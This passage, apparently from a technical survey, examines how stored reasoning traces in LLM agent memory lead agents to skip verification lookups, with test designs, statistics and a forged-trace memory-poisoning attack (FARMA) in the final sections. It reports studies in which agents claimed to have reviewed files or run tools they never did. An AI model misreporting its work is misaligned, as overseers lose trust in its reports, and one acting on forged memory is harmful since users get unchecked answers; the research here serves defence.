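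Reflections can also correct an agent's false belief about what it has done. In a simulated household, a common cause of failure was the agent's false belief that it was holding an object. Reflections eliminated almost all of these failures. A stored note can therefore cause or correct a mistaken belief that a step is complete, depending on what it contains and how well its writer understood the earlier run.

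ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank are designed to produce guidance that carries over to new tasks. According to Qiu and colleagues, ExpeL extracts insights through trial and error. Cao and colleagues report that Agent Workflow Memory extracts workflows from past runs and improved agents' ability to navigate websites. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memory as Belief* that ReasoningBank draws on both failed and successful runs. Their own system, BEAM, stores each strategy as a title, a summary and a reusable principle, and filters out task-specific details.

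This filtering affects the risk of skipped lookups. Qiu and colleagues tell a model to extract skills from successful runs as three to five general rules, without mentioning the runs. If the model follows these instructions, the rules may include advice to check a manager's nationality on the manager's own page, but they won't include a claim that the agent already checked the nationality of Liverpool's manager.

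An answer cache stores questions with their final answers. If a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the program returns the old answer without starting the agent. This form of reuse requires the least computation, and it skips every search by design. A plan cache stores only the steps, so the agent skips the planning but carries out the steps again, including the searches.

### Example, evidence or answer

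Whether a stored trace can replace a lookup depends on how the agent uses it. If the agent uses the trace as an example of how to search, it copies the method and gets its facts from new searches. If the agent treats the trace as evidence that a check took place, it accepts a claim in the trace and skips the search that would have tested it. If the agent treats the trace as a ready answer, it takes the conclusion and doesn't need to search.

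The fourth trace from the Anfield example can be used in all three ways. Suppose it records three searches: one that identified the club as Liverpool, one that found the manager's name and one that found the manager's nationality. After each search, the agent wrote that it had confirmed the result. Three months later, someone asks the same question, and the program retrieves this trace.

| Use of the trace | What the agent does | New searches |
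|---|---|---|
| Example | Looks up the club, the manager and the nationality again | 3 |
| Evidence | Accepts the club and the manager's name, and looks up only the nationality | 1 |
| Ready answer | Repeats the stored nationality | 0 |

If Liverpool has the same manager, all three uses give the right answer, and avoiding repeated searches is a benefit. If the club has changed managers, only the agent that uses the trace as an example will find out. The agent that uses it as evidence will look up the old manager's nationality. Its run will contain a search with an accurate result, so a reviewer who checks only that the agent searched before answering will miss the error.

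The stored text is identical in each case, so a builder cannot tell from the text alone how an agent will use it. Builders often intend it as an example. Srivastava and He describe retrieved traces as demonstrations, and Qiu and colleagues introduce them as examples in their prompts. But a model told to learn from an example has not been told to ignore the facts in it. Srivastava and He also assume that the agent trusts retrieved text and does not check its source.

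Changing how an entry is stored is a more dependable way to limit how an agent can use it. A plan without names or results can't serve as evidence about Liverpool's manager, whereas a raw trajectory can serve in any of the three ways. This doesn't fully protect against skipped verification, because an agent that imitates a trace with only one search may also stop after one search. But the trace then contains nothing the agent can use in place of the missing evidence, so it must rely on its parameters or guess.

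### Accuracy on question answering

Qiu and colleagues recently compared several forms of memory on HotpotQA. They gave each agent experience from a series of different tasks, including 800 HotpotQA training questions, then tested it on 100 new questions with at most seven steps each. They scored the answers by exact match. Synapse retrieves raw trajectories. AutoSkill extracts general skills from successful runs. LifeMem groups runs that follow a similar workflow, extracts skills from each group, and gives the agent the skills and up to four similar trajectories.

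| Model | No memory | Synapse | ExpeL | AutoSkill | LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 31 | 32 | 23 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 33 | 33 | 42 | 31 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39 | 37 | 38 | 30 | 46 |

LifeMem beat the agent without memory on all three models, by 4 to 7 points. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the fact that all three models improved is more convincing than any single gain. Retrieving raw trajectories never beat the agent without memory. AutoSkill scored lower than the agent without memory on all three models, by 15 points with GPT-4o-mini.

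Unrelated tasks in Synapse's store caused part of its poor performance. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 36 just after learning from the HotpotQA runs, and its score fell to 31 as runs from shopping, databases and web browsing accumulated. But even 36 was slightly below the 38 that the same model scored with no memory.

The agents also attempted FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with no stored FEVER runs. LifeMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 40% to 49% and DeepSeek's from 39% to 46%. With the extracted skills but no trajectories, the scores were 47% and 43%. Much of the benefit on this small test therefore came from the skills, which are general guidance and so the entries least likely to be mistaken for proof that a check took place. Across all tasks, including household simulations and online shopping, GPT-4o-mini gained more from trajectories than from skills, so leaving out trajectories would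 hurt some agents more than others.

None of these scores shows whether memory helped an agent search better or let it take facts from the store.

### Steps and cost

Shen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why stored experience can shorten a run. Let $H(Y \mid x)$ be the entropy of the agent's output $Y$ for a task $x$, which measures how uncertain the output is before the model writes it. Adding the stored text $c$ changes this uncertainty by the information gain

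$$I = H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid x, c).$$

If each token carries at least $h$ bits of uncertainty on average, the expected length of the output, $\tau$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid x, c] \leq \frac{H(Y \mid x) - I}{h}.$$

For example, if the output has 600 bits of uncertainty and $h$ is 0.5, the limit is 1,200 tokens. Stored text that removes 200 bits lowers the limit to 800. In the paper's experiments, outputs with lower estimated entropy were shorter, and lessons retrieved for the task reduced entropy more than randomly chosen lessons did.

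The formula does not depend on whether the stored text is true. A false statement that a check is complete could reduce uncertainty and shorten the run as much as a true one. A drop in steps after adding memory could therefore mean that the agent avoided unnecessary work or that it skipped needed checks, so a builder needs to know which steps disappeared.

Shen and colleagues tested stored experience on mathematics, online shopping and coding. Both raw runs and distilled lessons improved results and efficiency compared with an agent that had neither. Lessons worked better for shopping and coding, where the raw runs contained a lot of irrelevant detail, while raw reasoning worked slightly better for mathematics. Performance sometimes fell when the agent retrieved more raw runs. Keeping only one entry from each group of similar ones could work better than keeping the full store.

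Stored text also adds to the cost of a run because the model processes it again at each step, unless the program removes it. Two traces of 1,000 tokens each, kept in the prompt for seven steps, add 14,000 tokens of input, although providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed. Reuse saves money only if the steps it removes would have cost more than the added input.

In the REM study, Chen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 coding tasks, with a store of 300 earlier runs. REM puts a short document in the prompt at the start. If the agent then fails a test, REM shows it a more detailed record of the earlier edits for one turn only.

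Over three repetitions, the agent solved 27.6% of tasks with REM and 24.9% without it. It succeeded only with REM in 20 of the 297 paired runs and only without it in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.22$). With REM, cost fell by 17%, the average run went from 70 turns to 65, and the time per task dropped from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes.

Raw transcripts, by contrast, increased the cost. Chen and colleagues gave the agent the full transcript of the earlier run labelled in the benchmark as related to the new task, so retrieval errors could not affect the results. The agent took only 50 turns, but the transcript was so long that the cost rose by 70%. The agent solved 24 of the 99 tasks, compared with 23 without memory in the matching repetition. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent used the transcript in place of some of its own exploration, without solving more problems.

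### Gains for weaker agents, losses for stronger ones

Chen and colleagues then compared five models. The three weaker models, which solved at most 31.3% of tasks unaided, each gained between 1 and 4 points from the short document. The two stronger models solved more than 47% unaided and lost between 2 and 9 points under every form of memory tested. With full REM, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%, a loss of eight tasks. Giving the models the document from the correct earlier run did not change the pattern, so bad retrieval does not explain it. They suggest that the stored solution replaced reasoning that would have led a strong agent to the fault anyway.

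Each model had one run per condition in this comparison, so the size of the losses is uncertain. In other studies, stronger models did not consistently gain less from memory. In LifeMem's average over all tasks, memory added 15 points for GPT-4o-mini but only 7 for DeepSeek, which started from a higher score. On HotpotQA alone, however, GPT-4o-mini gained the least. ReMe's gains on two tool-use benchmarks also did not shrink as models got larger. It added 7 points for Qwen3-8B, 9 for Qwen3-14B and 8 for Qwen3-32B. But without memory, even Qwen3-32B succeeded in only 41% of attempts, which may be below the level of performance at which Chen and colleagues saw losses.

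A question-answering agent could suffer an equivalent loss by skipping a good search it would otherwise have made, because a stored trace offers a shorter route. The coding results make this plausible but don't show that it happens. Chen and colleagues suggest trying each model without memory first and using the result to decide whether to attach a store.

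## How to test whether stored reasoning causes skipped lookups

A builder can run an agent with and without its stored reasoning to see whether that reasoning changes accuracy and cost. To learn whether it also makes the agent skip lookups, the builder has to decide in advance which lookups each question needs and then check whether the agent ran them.

### Setting up the test

The test should use questions that the model can't answer from its parameters. Otherwise, the model may skip a lookup because it already knows the answer rather than because of the store. Fictional worlds like those in *PhantomWiki* meet this condition by design. With real facts, the builder can ask each question several times without tools and drop the ones the model gets right.

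Next, the builder lists the facts that each question requires the agent to look up, with a passage that confirms each one. For the nationality of Liverpool's manager, the list would include who manages the club now and where that person is from. A lookup counts only if the agent searched for the fact, or opened a page to find it, during the current run and before answering. If the agent takes the manager's name from a stored trace and looks up only that person's nationality, it hasn't looked up who manages the club now. If the agent searched for the right fact and found nothing, the builder should record that separately as a failed lookup.

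Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a similarly concrete rule for agents that review files. They counted a file as touched only if a tool result contained at least one line found in no other file. A command that only named the file did not count.

The builder then runs every question with several versions of the store, keeping the model, instructions, tools and document collection the same.

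| Contents of the store | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows how often the agent skips lookups anyway |
| Genuine traces from unrelated questions | Shows the effect of a longer prompt |
| Genuine traces from similar questions | Shows the effect of ordinary reuse |
| Forged traces | Shows the effect of an attack |

Each run should start from a saved copy of the store, without any traces from other test runs.

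### Checking the log instead of the agent's account

The agent's trusted code should record each tool call as it runs, with its inputs and result, in an execution ledger, a log that the agent can't change. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a version that the agent can read but not edit. A separate program compares the ledger with the agent's own account of its actions and flags any that appear in only one of them.

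The log has to record calls that ran, because a request in the model's output may never run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 older models in a ReAct loop with simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. Depending on the model, the agent reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs. This happened partly because the program running the loop stopped as soon as it found a final answer. In 462 of the proprietary models' 469 runs without a tool call, the model had written a request and a final answer together, so the program stopped before running the request.

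In a small pilot, Gurram also gave four OpenAI models real tools, including web search. The models answered confidently without a successful tool call in 11.6% of runs, compared with 13.8% on the same tasks with simulated tools.

Newer models also misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks, such as auditing code for security problems, and compared the final reports with the tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though all the files would have fitted in its context. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Runs with false claims missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult, so these rates probably overstate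 the problem on easier work. But they show that a false note about checking can enter a store without an attacker.

The same problem appears in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases. Agents clearly claimed completion in 717 final summaries, but 32% of those summaries came from runs that had not achieved all the required outcomes.

An agent's failure to mention a search is also poor evidence that it skipped the search. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. They also had a language model judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. In a sample checked by hand, the model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the log did not support. Fixed rules are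 therefore safer where the builder can write them, and a person should check a sample of any model's verdicts.

A model used as a judge can also mistake a stored note for verification. Under the checklist in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), the judge must flag phrases such as "as we determined earlier" if no verification came before them, but it can also trace a claim to "prior context", which could include a stored note. For this test, only tool results from the current run should count as evidence.

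### Four possible outcomes

Each run either includes the required lookup or skips it, and its answer is either right or wrong. The counts below are invented and cover 100 questions that each need one lookup.

| Lookup | Answer | Runs with an empty store | Runs with genuine traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | Right | 70 | 40 |
| Made | Wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Skipped | Right | 8 | 40 |
| Skipped | Wrong | 7 | 14 |

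The store appears to help slightly, with accuracy rising from 78% to 80%, but skipped lookups also rise from 15% to 54%, and half of the correct answers now come from runs that skipped the lookup.

An agent that skips a lookup and answers correctly has still failed to check, because it would have given the same answer if the fact had changed. If those 40 answers came from stored traces and a fifth of them go out of date, eight become wrong and accuracy falls to 72%, even though the agent behaves as before. A builder can test for this by editing the document collection to contradict the stored answer, then seeing which answer the agent gives.

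Tests of customer-service agents show that outcome scores can miss many faults. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models and found that 27 to 78% of the runs that were scored as successes had faults such as breaking a rule or misinforming the customer. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. When only successes without these faults were counted, the rates fell to 16% for Mistral and 27% for Kimi. GPT-5 judged the faults, and human reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of the judgements they checked.

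Those faults include much more than skipped steps. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) offers a closer match, reporting 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Such a run could still earn a perfect score because the scoring covered only the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer.

### Comparing clean and poisoned runs

Research on forged traces usually reports only the attack success rate. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) run each task once with an empty memory (the clean run) and once after adding forged entries (the poisoned run). An attack counts as successful only if the agent acts carefully in the clean run and takes the attacker's intended action in the poisoned run. For a question-answering agent, that means making the lookup in the clean run and skipping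 it in the poisoned run.

Let $C_i = 1$ if the agent makes the lookup in the clean run of trial $i$, and let $P_i = 1$ if it skips the lookup in the poisoned run. Both are 0 otherwise. Over $n$ trials, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i P_i.$$

This definition avoids blaming the attack for lookups that the agent skips anyway, but it also puts a ceiling on the rate. If the agent skips the lookup in a share $b$ of clean runs, then $C_i = 1$ in only $n(1-b)$ trials. Since $P_i$ is never more than 1,

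$$\text{ASR} \leq \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i = 1 - b.$$

Here are invented counts for 50 trials:

| | Lookup made in poisoned run | Lookup skipped in poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookup made in clean run** | 3 | 27 |
| **Lookup skipped in clean run** | 2 | 18 |

The agent skips the lookup in 20 of 50 clean runs, so $b = 0.4$ and the attack success rate can't exceed 60%. The actual rate is 27/50, or 54%. The attack changed the agent's behaviour in 27 of the 30 trials where it could, or 90%. If another agent made every lookup in its clean runs, the same 54% would mean that it resisted the attack almost half the time.

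A report should therefore give the attack success rate, $b$, and the share of careful trials that changed. Karamchandani and colleagues' results table gives only the attack success rate, so their figure of 52% for an undefended question-answering agent is hard to interpret.

One of Gurram's experiments shows how this kind of limit can make an agent look robust. He replaced a value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong one, such as a different city, and compared the results with unaltered runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%. It ran no tools in 165 of the 175 altered runs, so there was rarely a call to corrupt, and almost all of its answers were already wrong.

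The clean run uses an empty memory, so the attack success rate also can't separate the effect of forgery from the effect of having any relevant traces. If genuine traces cause almost as many skipped lookups as forged ones, the builder's main problem is reusing traces at all, whether or not they are forged.

### Separating the effect from chance

An agent may make a lookup in one run and skip it in the next, even if nothing has changed. Suppose it skips with probability $q$ in every run, independently, and the forged entries have no effect. The expected attack success rate is then

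$$(1-q)\,q.$$

For $q = 0.4$ this is 24%, so a harmless entry would appear to succeed in about a quarter of trials. The figure is lower if the agent reliably makes the lookup on some questions and reliably skips it on others. Using the same random seed for both runs doesn't solve the problem, because the stored traces change the prompt and therefore the model's word probabilities.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores still vary between runs when the model's temperature is set to 0, so that it should always pick the most likely token. They ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. For a given agent and setting, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

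Other tests have produced steadier totals. In *MemCode* (2026), six repeats of a memory test with 1,540 questions differed by only 0.84 points. But a paired test depends on the results for individual questions, which can change even when the total is steady, since new errors and new successes cancel out. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 gave different verdicts on about 15% of tasks.

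The remedy is to repeat the no-memory runs. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, ran an agent without memory three times on each task and took the majority result as its usual one. They then ran it without memory three more times, and it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. That figure is the baseline for what they call Regression, the rate at which an agent with memory fails tasks it usually solves without memory.

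The same method works for lookups. A builder can select the questions on which the agent makes the lookup in at least two of three clean runs, then compare the poisoned runs with fresh clean runs on those questions. The fresh runs are necessary because the agent will have made some of the original lookups by chance and will skip a few of them the next time even without an attack.

It also helps to count changes in both directions. In 27 of the 50 invented trials, the agent skipped the lookup only in the poisoned run, and in 2 it skipped the lookup only in the clean run. The net increase in skipped lookups is $(27-2)/50$, or 50 percentage points. If the forged entries had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and McNemar's test gives a probability of about 2 in a million for a split at least this uneven.

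Gurram used it on 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. The agent was wrong only with the altered value in 286 pairs and only without it in 47, so the altered value raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points. When three language models judged the same answers using descriptions of the tasks but no correct answers, the estimated increase was only 2.5 points.

### How much a small test can show

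A rate measured in 50 trials is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If an event occurs in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For the invented 27 successes in 50 trials, $\hat{p} = 0.54$ and the formula becomes

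$$\frac{0.5784 \pm 0.1434}{1.0768},$$

which gives a range from 40.4% to 67.0%. With 216 successes in 400 trials, also 54%, the range would narrow to between 49.1% and 58.8%.

If the event never occurs, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}.$$

| Trials with no skipped lookups | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 11.4% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 73 | 5.0% |
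| 381 | 1.0% |

A test with no skipped lookups in 50 trials therefore can't rule out a rate of one in twenty. (The limit of nearly 6% given earlier for ReAct's fifty failures is slightly lower because it comes from a one-sided calculation.)

The formula can also help check published results. Karamchandani and colleagues state that each of their results comes from 50 trials, but the interval they give for a shopping agent with their defence, 0 to 11.4%, matches zero successes in 30 trials.

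All these intervals assume independent trials. Five runs on each of ten questions give less information than one run on each of fifty, because runs on the same question tend to have similar results. Gurram allowed for this by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs to calculate the intervals for his paired comparisons. A builder with a fixed budget should usually add questions first, and repeat each one only enough to measure how much the agent's results vary by chance.

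## How genuine stored reasoning leads to wrong answers

A stored trace can lead an agent to a wrong answer even if no attacker has touched the store. The trace may have been wrong when the program saved it, it may have gone out of date since, or it may be right but answer a different question. All three failures can appear in the new run's log as a missing verification lookup, so a builder needs the log of the run that produced the trace to tell them apart. The program should therefore keep those logs and record which entries it retrieves for each question.

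### Traces that were wrong when saved

An agent can learn a false rule from successful runs. Lee and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent types commands. In one kind of task, the agent must look at an object under a desk lamp, and it succeeds only if it is holding the object while the lamp is on. ExpeL, which turns past runs into general advice, wrongly concluded from several successful runs that the object could also lie beside the lit lamp.

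One of those runs contradicts the rule. The lamp was on from the fourth turn with a pencil next to it, but the game continued until the agent picked up the pencil on the eighth. In a later task, an agent that followed the rule turned on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task done and failed. It had solved the same task without memory.

Checking against the log of the earlier run is enough to expose this error. In a question-answering agent, the same check would catch a trace that lists a nationality as confirmed when no search for it ran. If the search ran but the agent misread the page, the log will contain the search, so someone has to read the result to find the mistake.

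These errors can spread because agents tend to copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call the experience-following property. Some of that resemblance would occur without copying, since similar tasks often have similar solutions.

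In a more convincing test on the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct paths. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the examples had been causing errors in new runs. When the agent stored every run, or every run that a language model approved, it fell further behind the corrected version over time.

They also compared four rules for adding runs to the store. The scores are percentages of tasks completed correctly.

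| Runs added to the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

When the health-records agent stored every run, it answered only 13% of questions correctly, so about seven in eight of the entries it added recorded failures. The strictest storage rule did best on all three tasks, but it requires reference answers. Having a language model approve entries is more realistic. This nearly doubled the health-records score, but the driving agent did worse than when it added no entries.

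Deleting stored entries can also lower accuracy if the judge is unreliable. On network attacks, deleting entries with a poor record lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model did the judging. The same rule raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the judgements were based on the correct answers.

The health-records agent is the closest of the three to a question-answering agent, but it copies code, which still has to query the database. Its errors are therefore evidence that bad methods spread through a store, but they don't show how often an agent would copy a fact and skip the lookup.

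Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a process it calls error reproduction, in which a stored lesson influences how the agent acts, the program saves traces of the resulting runs, and a model later extracts the same lesson from those traces. Suppose an agent has wrongly learned that a club's page always names the current manager, and it answers ten questions without checking further. If the builder then deletes the lesson, the ten stored traces remain, and a model that looks for patterns in them may well write the lesson again.

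Wang and colleagues tested three models on household, shopping and science tasks over ten rounds of learning. Storing lessons alongside runs gave worse results than storing runs alone in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type, though some differences were small. With Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, adding lessons lowered success from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% it achieved with plain ReAct. With Gemma-4-31B, adding lessons helped on two of the three task types.

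These losses don't prove that errors in earlier lessons led to errors in later ones, because an agent that followed poor lessons directly would also do worse. Wang and colleagues did find associations between earlier and later lessons, but they describe these only as consistent with error reproduction.

### Traces that have gone out of date

Yao and colleagues found a HotpotQA question about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created, so the official answer was out of date. The model answered wrongly when it relied on its own knowledge, with or without chain of thought. The version that could search but didn't write thoughts also failed. Only ReAct, which did both, found the current size.

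Suppose an agent had answered this question before the hotel grew. It searched for the hotel, read the correct size and wrote that it had confirmed the figure, and the program stored the trace. When someone asks the same question years later, the program retrieves the trace because it matches perfectly, and the agent gives the old size without searching. If the user asks whether it checked, the agent can point to the trace, which records a real check.

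The log of the original run doesn't show the error, because the search ran, the page supported the answer, and the agent read it correctly. The only reason for doubt is the date of the search, and confirming whether the answer still holds requires a new lookup. This is a reason to set a freshness limit, an age beyond which an earlier lookup no longer counts as a check.

The outdated label also makes it unreliable for testing the agent or choosing which traces to keep. Scored against that label, ReAct's up-to-date answer is wrong and the old answer is right, so a program that stores only successful runs would reject the new trace and keep the old one. A builder testing with these labels would count the agent's repeated answer as correct with a skipped lookup, and would see no drop in accuracy.

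Rules that delete entries with a poor record can be slow to catch an outdated fact. Xiong and colleagues use much the same rule as ReMe, deleting an often-retrieved entry once its average score is no higher than a threshold $\beta$. If an entry led to $s$ right answers before the fact changed and only wrong answers afterwards, the number of wrong answers needed to remove it is

$$f \geq s\,\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}.$$

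With $\beta = 0.5$ and 20 right answers, the agent has to give 20 wrong answers before the program deletes the entry, and the rule works only if the judge detects that the new answers are wrong.

Xiong and colleagues also tested how their agents coped when the kind of task changed. They sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups and presented one group after another. Performance generally stayed close to what it was without these shifts. But the correct solutions to earlier tasks hadn't changed, so this test doesn't show how an agent copes with outdated facts.

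### Traces that answer a different question

In Yao and colleagues' example run, the agent chose the American one of two regions called the High Plains. If someone later asked for the elevation of the other region, this trace would probably match the question closely, but its confirmed elevation, though accurate and up to date, would be for the wrong region.

The log of the original run contains no mistake here either. A reader can find the error by comparing the page the earlier run opened with the page the new question needs. The new run may even include an accurate search about the wrong subject, as in the example of Liverpool's old manager.

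Advice can be misapplied in the same way. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a user asked an agent to carry out the request in a text message from Ronald, who wanted an Amazon order and a payment request. The agent's memory contained advice to reply by text when a contact asks for information. The advice was sound for other tasks, but Ronald hadn't asked for a reply. The agent cited the advice, sent him a confirmation and failed the task because of the extra message.

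Poor matches are common even when the store contains a good one. In Chen and colleagues' coding tests, choosing the entry with the most similar embedding found the run labelled as related for 62.6% of tasks. Having a language model choose among the five closest entries raised this to 68.7%. Four existing memory systems found the related run for 23.2% to 55.6% of tasks. These figures may understate how often retrieval was useful, since other past runs could also have helped.

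Obviously irrelevant text may do less harm than a near match. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent the summary of an unrelated run, the agent mentioned only 3.4% of the file and function names in it, compared with 45.7% for a summary of the related run. The unrelated summary also had little effect on how many tasks the agent solved. The agent apparently ignored most of what didn't fit. A trace about the wrong High Plains would be harder to dismiss because nearly every word in it fits the question.

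A shared store adds another kind of mismatch, where a different person asks a question in the same words. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe agents that serve a whole team or organisation from one body of stored knowledge. Information that is valid for one user can then worsen another user's result, although nobody intended harm.

Suppose an employee in London asks how many days of leave staff receive, and the agent finds the answer in the London office's handbook. A colleague in Paris then asks the same question in the same words. The new question has a similarity of 1 to the stored one, so no similarity threshold will exclude the stored trace. The trace is also recent, and the agent did run the search it records. The log shows the mismatch between the London answer and the Paris question only if it also records who asked and which office's rules applied.

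Privacy research has examined the same retrieval path. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues of agents disclosing one user's information to another. They traced the problem to retrieval from a common pool. In experiments with synthetic users, any one of three measures was enough to prevent it: giving each user a separate store, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owned the retrieved text. The study was about disclosure rather than wrong answers, but any of these measures would also keep the London trace from the Paris employee. However, colleagues who could safely share a trace would have to repeat each other's searches.

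### How often memory breaks a task the agent could solve

An average score can hide these failures because memory also helps on other tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore report Gain, the share of usually failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, alongside Regression, the share of usually solved tasks that it fails with memory. For task $i$, let $B_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeds in most of three runs without memory, and 0 otherwise. Let $M_{i,t}$ be 1 if it succeeds with memory in trial $t$, and 0 otherwise. Then

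$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=1 \mid B_i=0),$$

$$\text{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t}=0 \mid B_i=1).$$

Their results for ExpeL on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, show why gains and losses should be counted separately. Without memory, the agent usually failed 52 of the tasks and usually solved 158. With ExpeL, it solved an average of 21.0 of the 52 and failed an average of 20.3 of the 158. The net change was less than one task, although the outcome changed on about 41. Some of those changes would have happened by chance.

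Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The agent starts with the lessons and can follow the links if a lesson seems incomplete or doubtful. For comparison, they gave another agent the same lessons without the links.

| Condition | Regression | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons with links to source runs | 4.5% | 90.2 |
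| The same lessons alone | 6.5% | 87.0 |
| No memory | 9.7% (on rerunning) | 79.5 |

Both versions had lower Regression than rerunning the agent without memory, so on tasks the agent usually solved, the lessons prevented more failures than they caused. The links also increased Gain, from 27 points above the no-memory rerun to 35.

To find out what went wrong when memory seemed to hurt, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. The failures came from WikiTrace, its version without links, and three earlier memory methods. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they first diverged, and chose a cause for the failure.

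| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a sound item outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| It misread or misused a sound item | 45 | 13% |
| It followed a sound item but missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| The judge found no link to memory | 171 | 48% |

The judge therefore traced 184 failures, or 52%, to an item the agent had followed. The agent might still have failed in some of these cases without memory. The judge also relied on the agent's written reasoning, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect what caused the failure. The mix of causes also varied by method. Wrong items accounted for 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of the 68 from Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable series of steps.

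The links helped most with errors that a source run can expose. Wrong and out-of-scope items accounted for 13 failures with links and 26 without. Lessons drawn only from failed runs were particularly risky without links, with Regression of 9.3% on crafting tasks and 9.4% on science tasks. With links, these rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%. But on the household, crafting and science tasks, the agent opened a source run in only 22% of its runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

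The benchmarks covered household chores, crafting, science experiments and tool use, but not open question answering, and the judge had no category for outdated items. The missing category matters because a link to the source run would not show that a fact was outdated. An agent that followed the link from the hotel trace would find a genuine search and a page that supported the old answer.

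## How forged reasoning makes an agent answer without checking

The hotel trace recorded a real search. A forged trace is an entry that an attacker writes to look like a record of the agent's work, although the agent never did that work. If the agent relies on the entry, it skips a lookup, and the log of the new run looks the same as it would after a genuine trace.

Karamchandani and colleagues built an attack of this kind, the Forged Amplifying Rationale Memory Attack (FARMA), and tried it on a question-answering agent, a medical-records agent and a shopping agent. Rahman and Kim then wrote their own versions of the attack and the three tasks in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026). On question answering, the attack worked in about half the trials in the first study and all of them in the second. The two studies set up the task differently, which probably explains much of the gap.

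### What the attacker can and cannot do

FARMA's attacker can keep adding entries to the agent's long-term memory. This access might come from a compromised plugin that can write to memory, a store shared by several users or agents, or an insider with database access. The attacker also knows what any developer using the same framework could find out, including the fields of a memory entry and published examples of genuine traces. One field names the entry's writer, and the attacker fills it in with the agent's own label.

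The attacker can't change the model or its system prompt, watch the agent work, or read what the agent has written to memory. The attacker also doesn't need to do anything when the user asks a question, because the forged entries are already in the store and the agent retrieves them for similar questions.

Under these conditions, the program's own log of tool calls stays accurate and would show that the recorded search never ran. But an ordinary agent with a reasoning store reads the entry without checking it against any log.

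### How a false record differs from a false fact or an instruction

Suppose an attacker wants an agent to keep naming Liverpool's old manager after the club has appointed a new one. The attacker could plant any of these entries:

| Planted entry | What it misstates | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, such as the old manager's name | The world | Looking up the fact |
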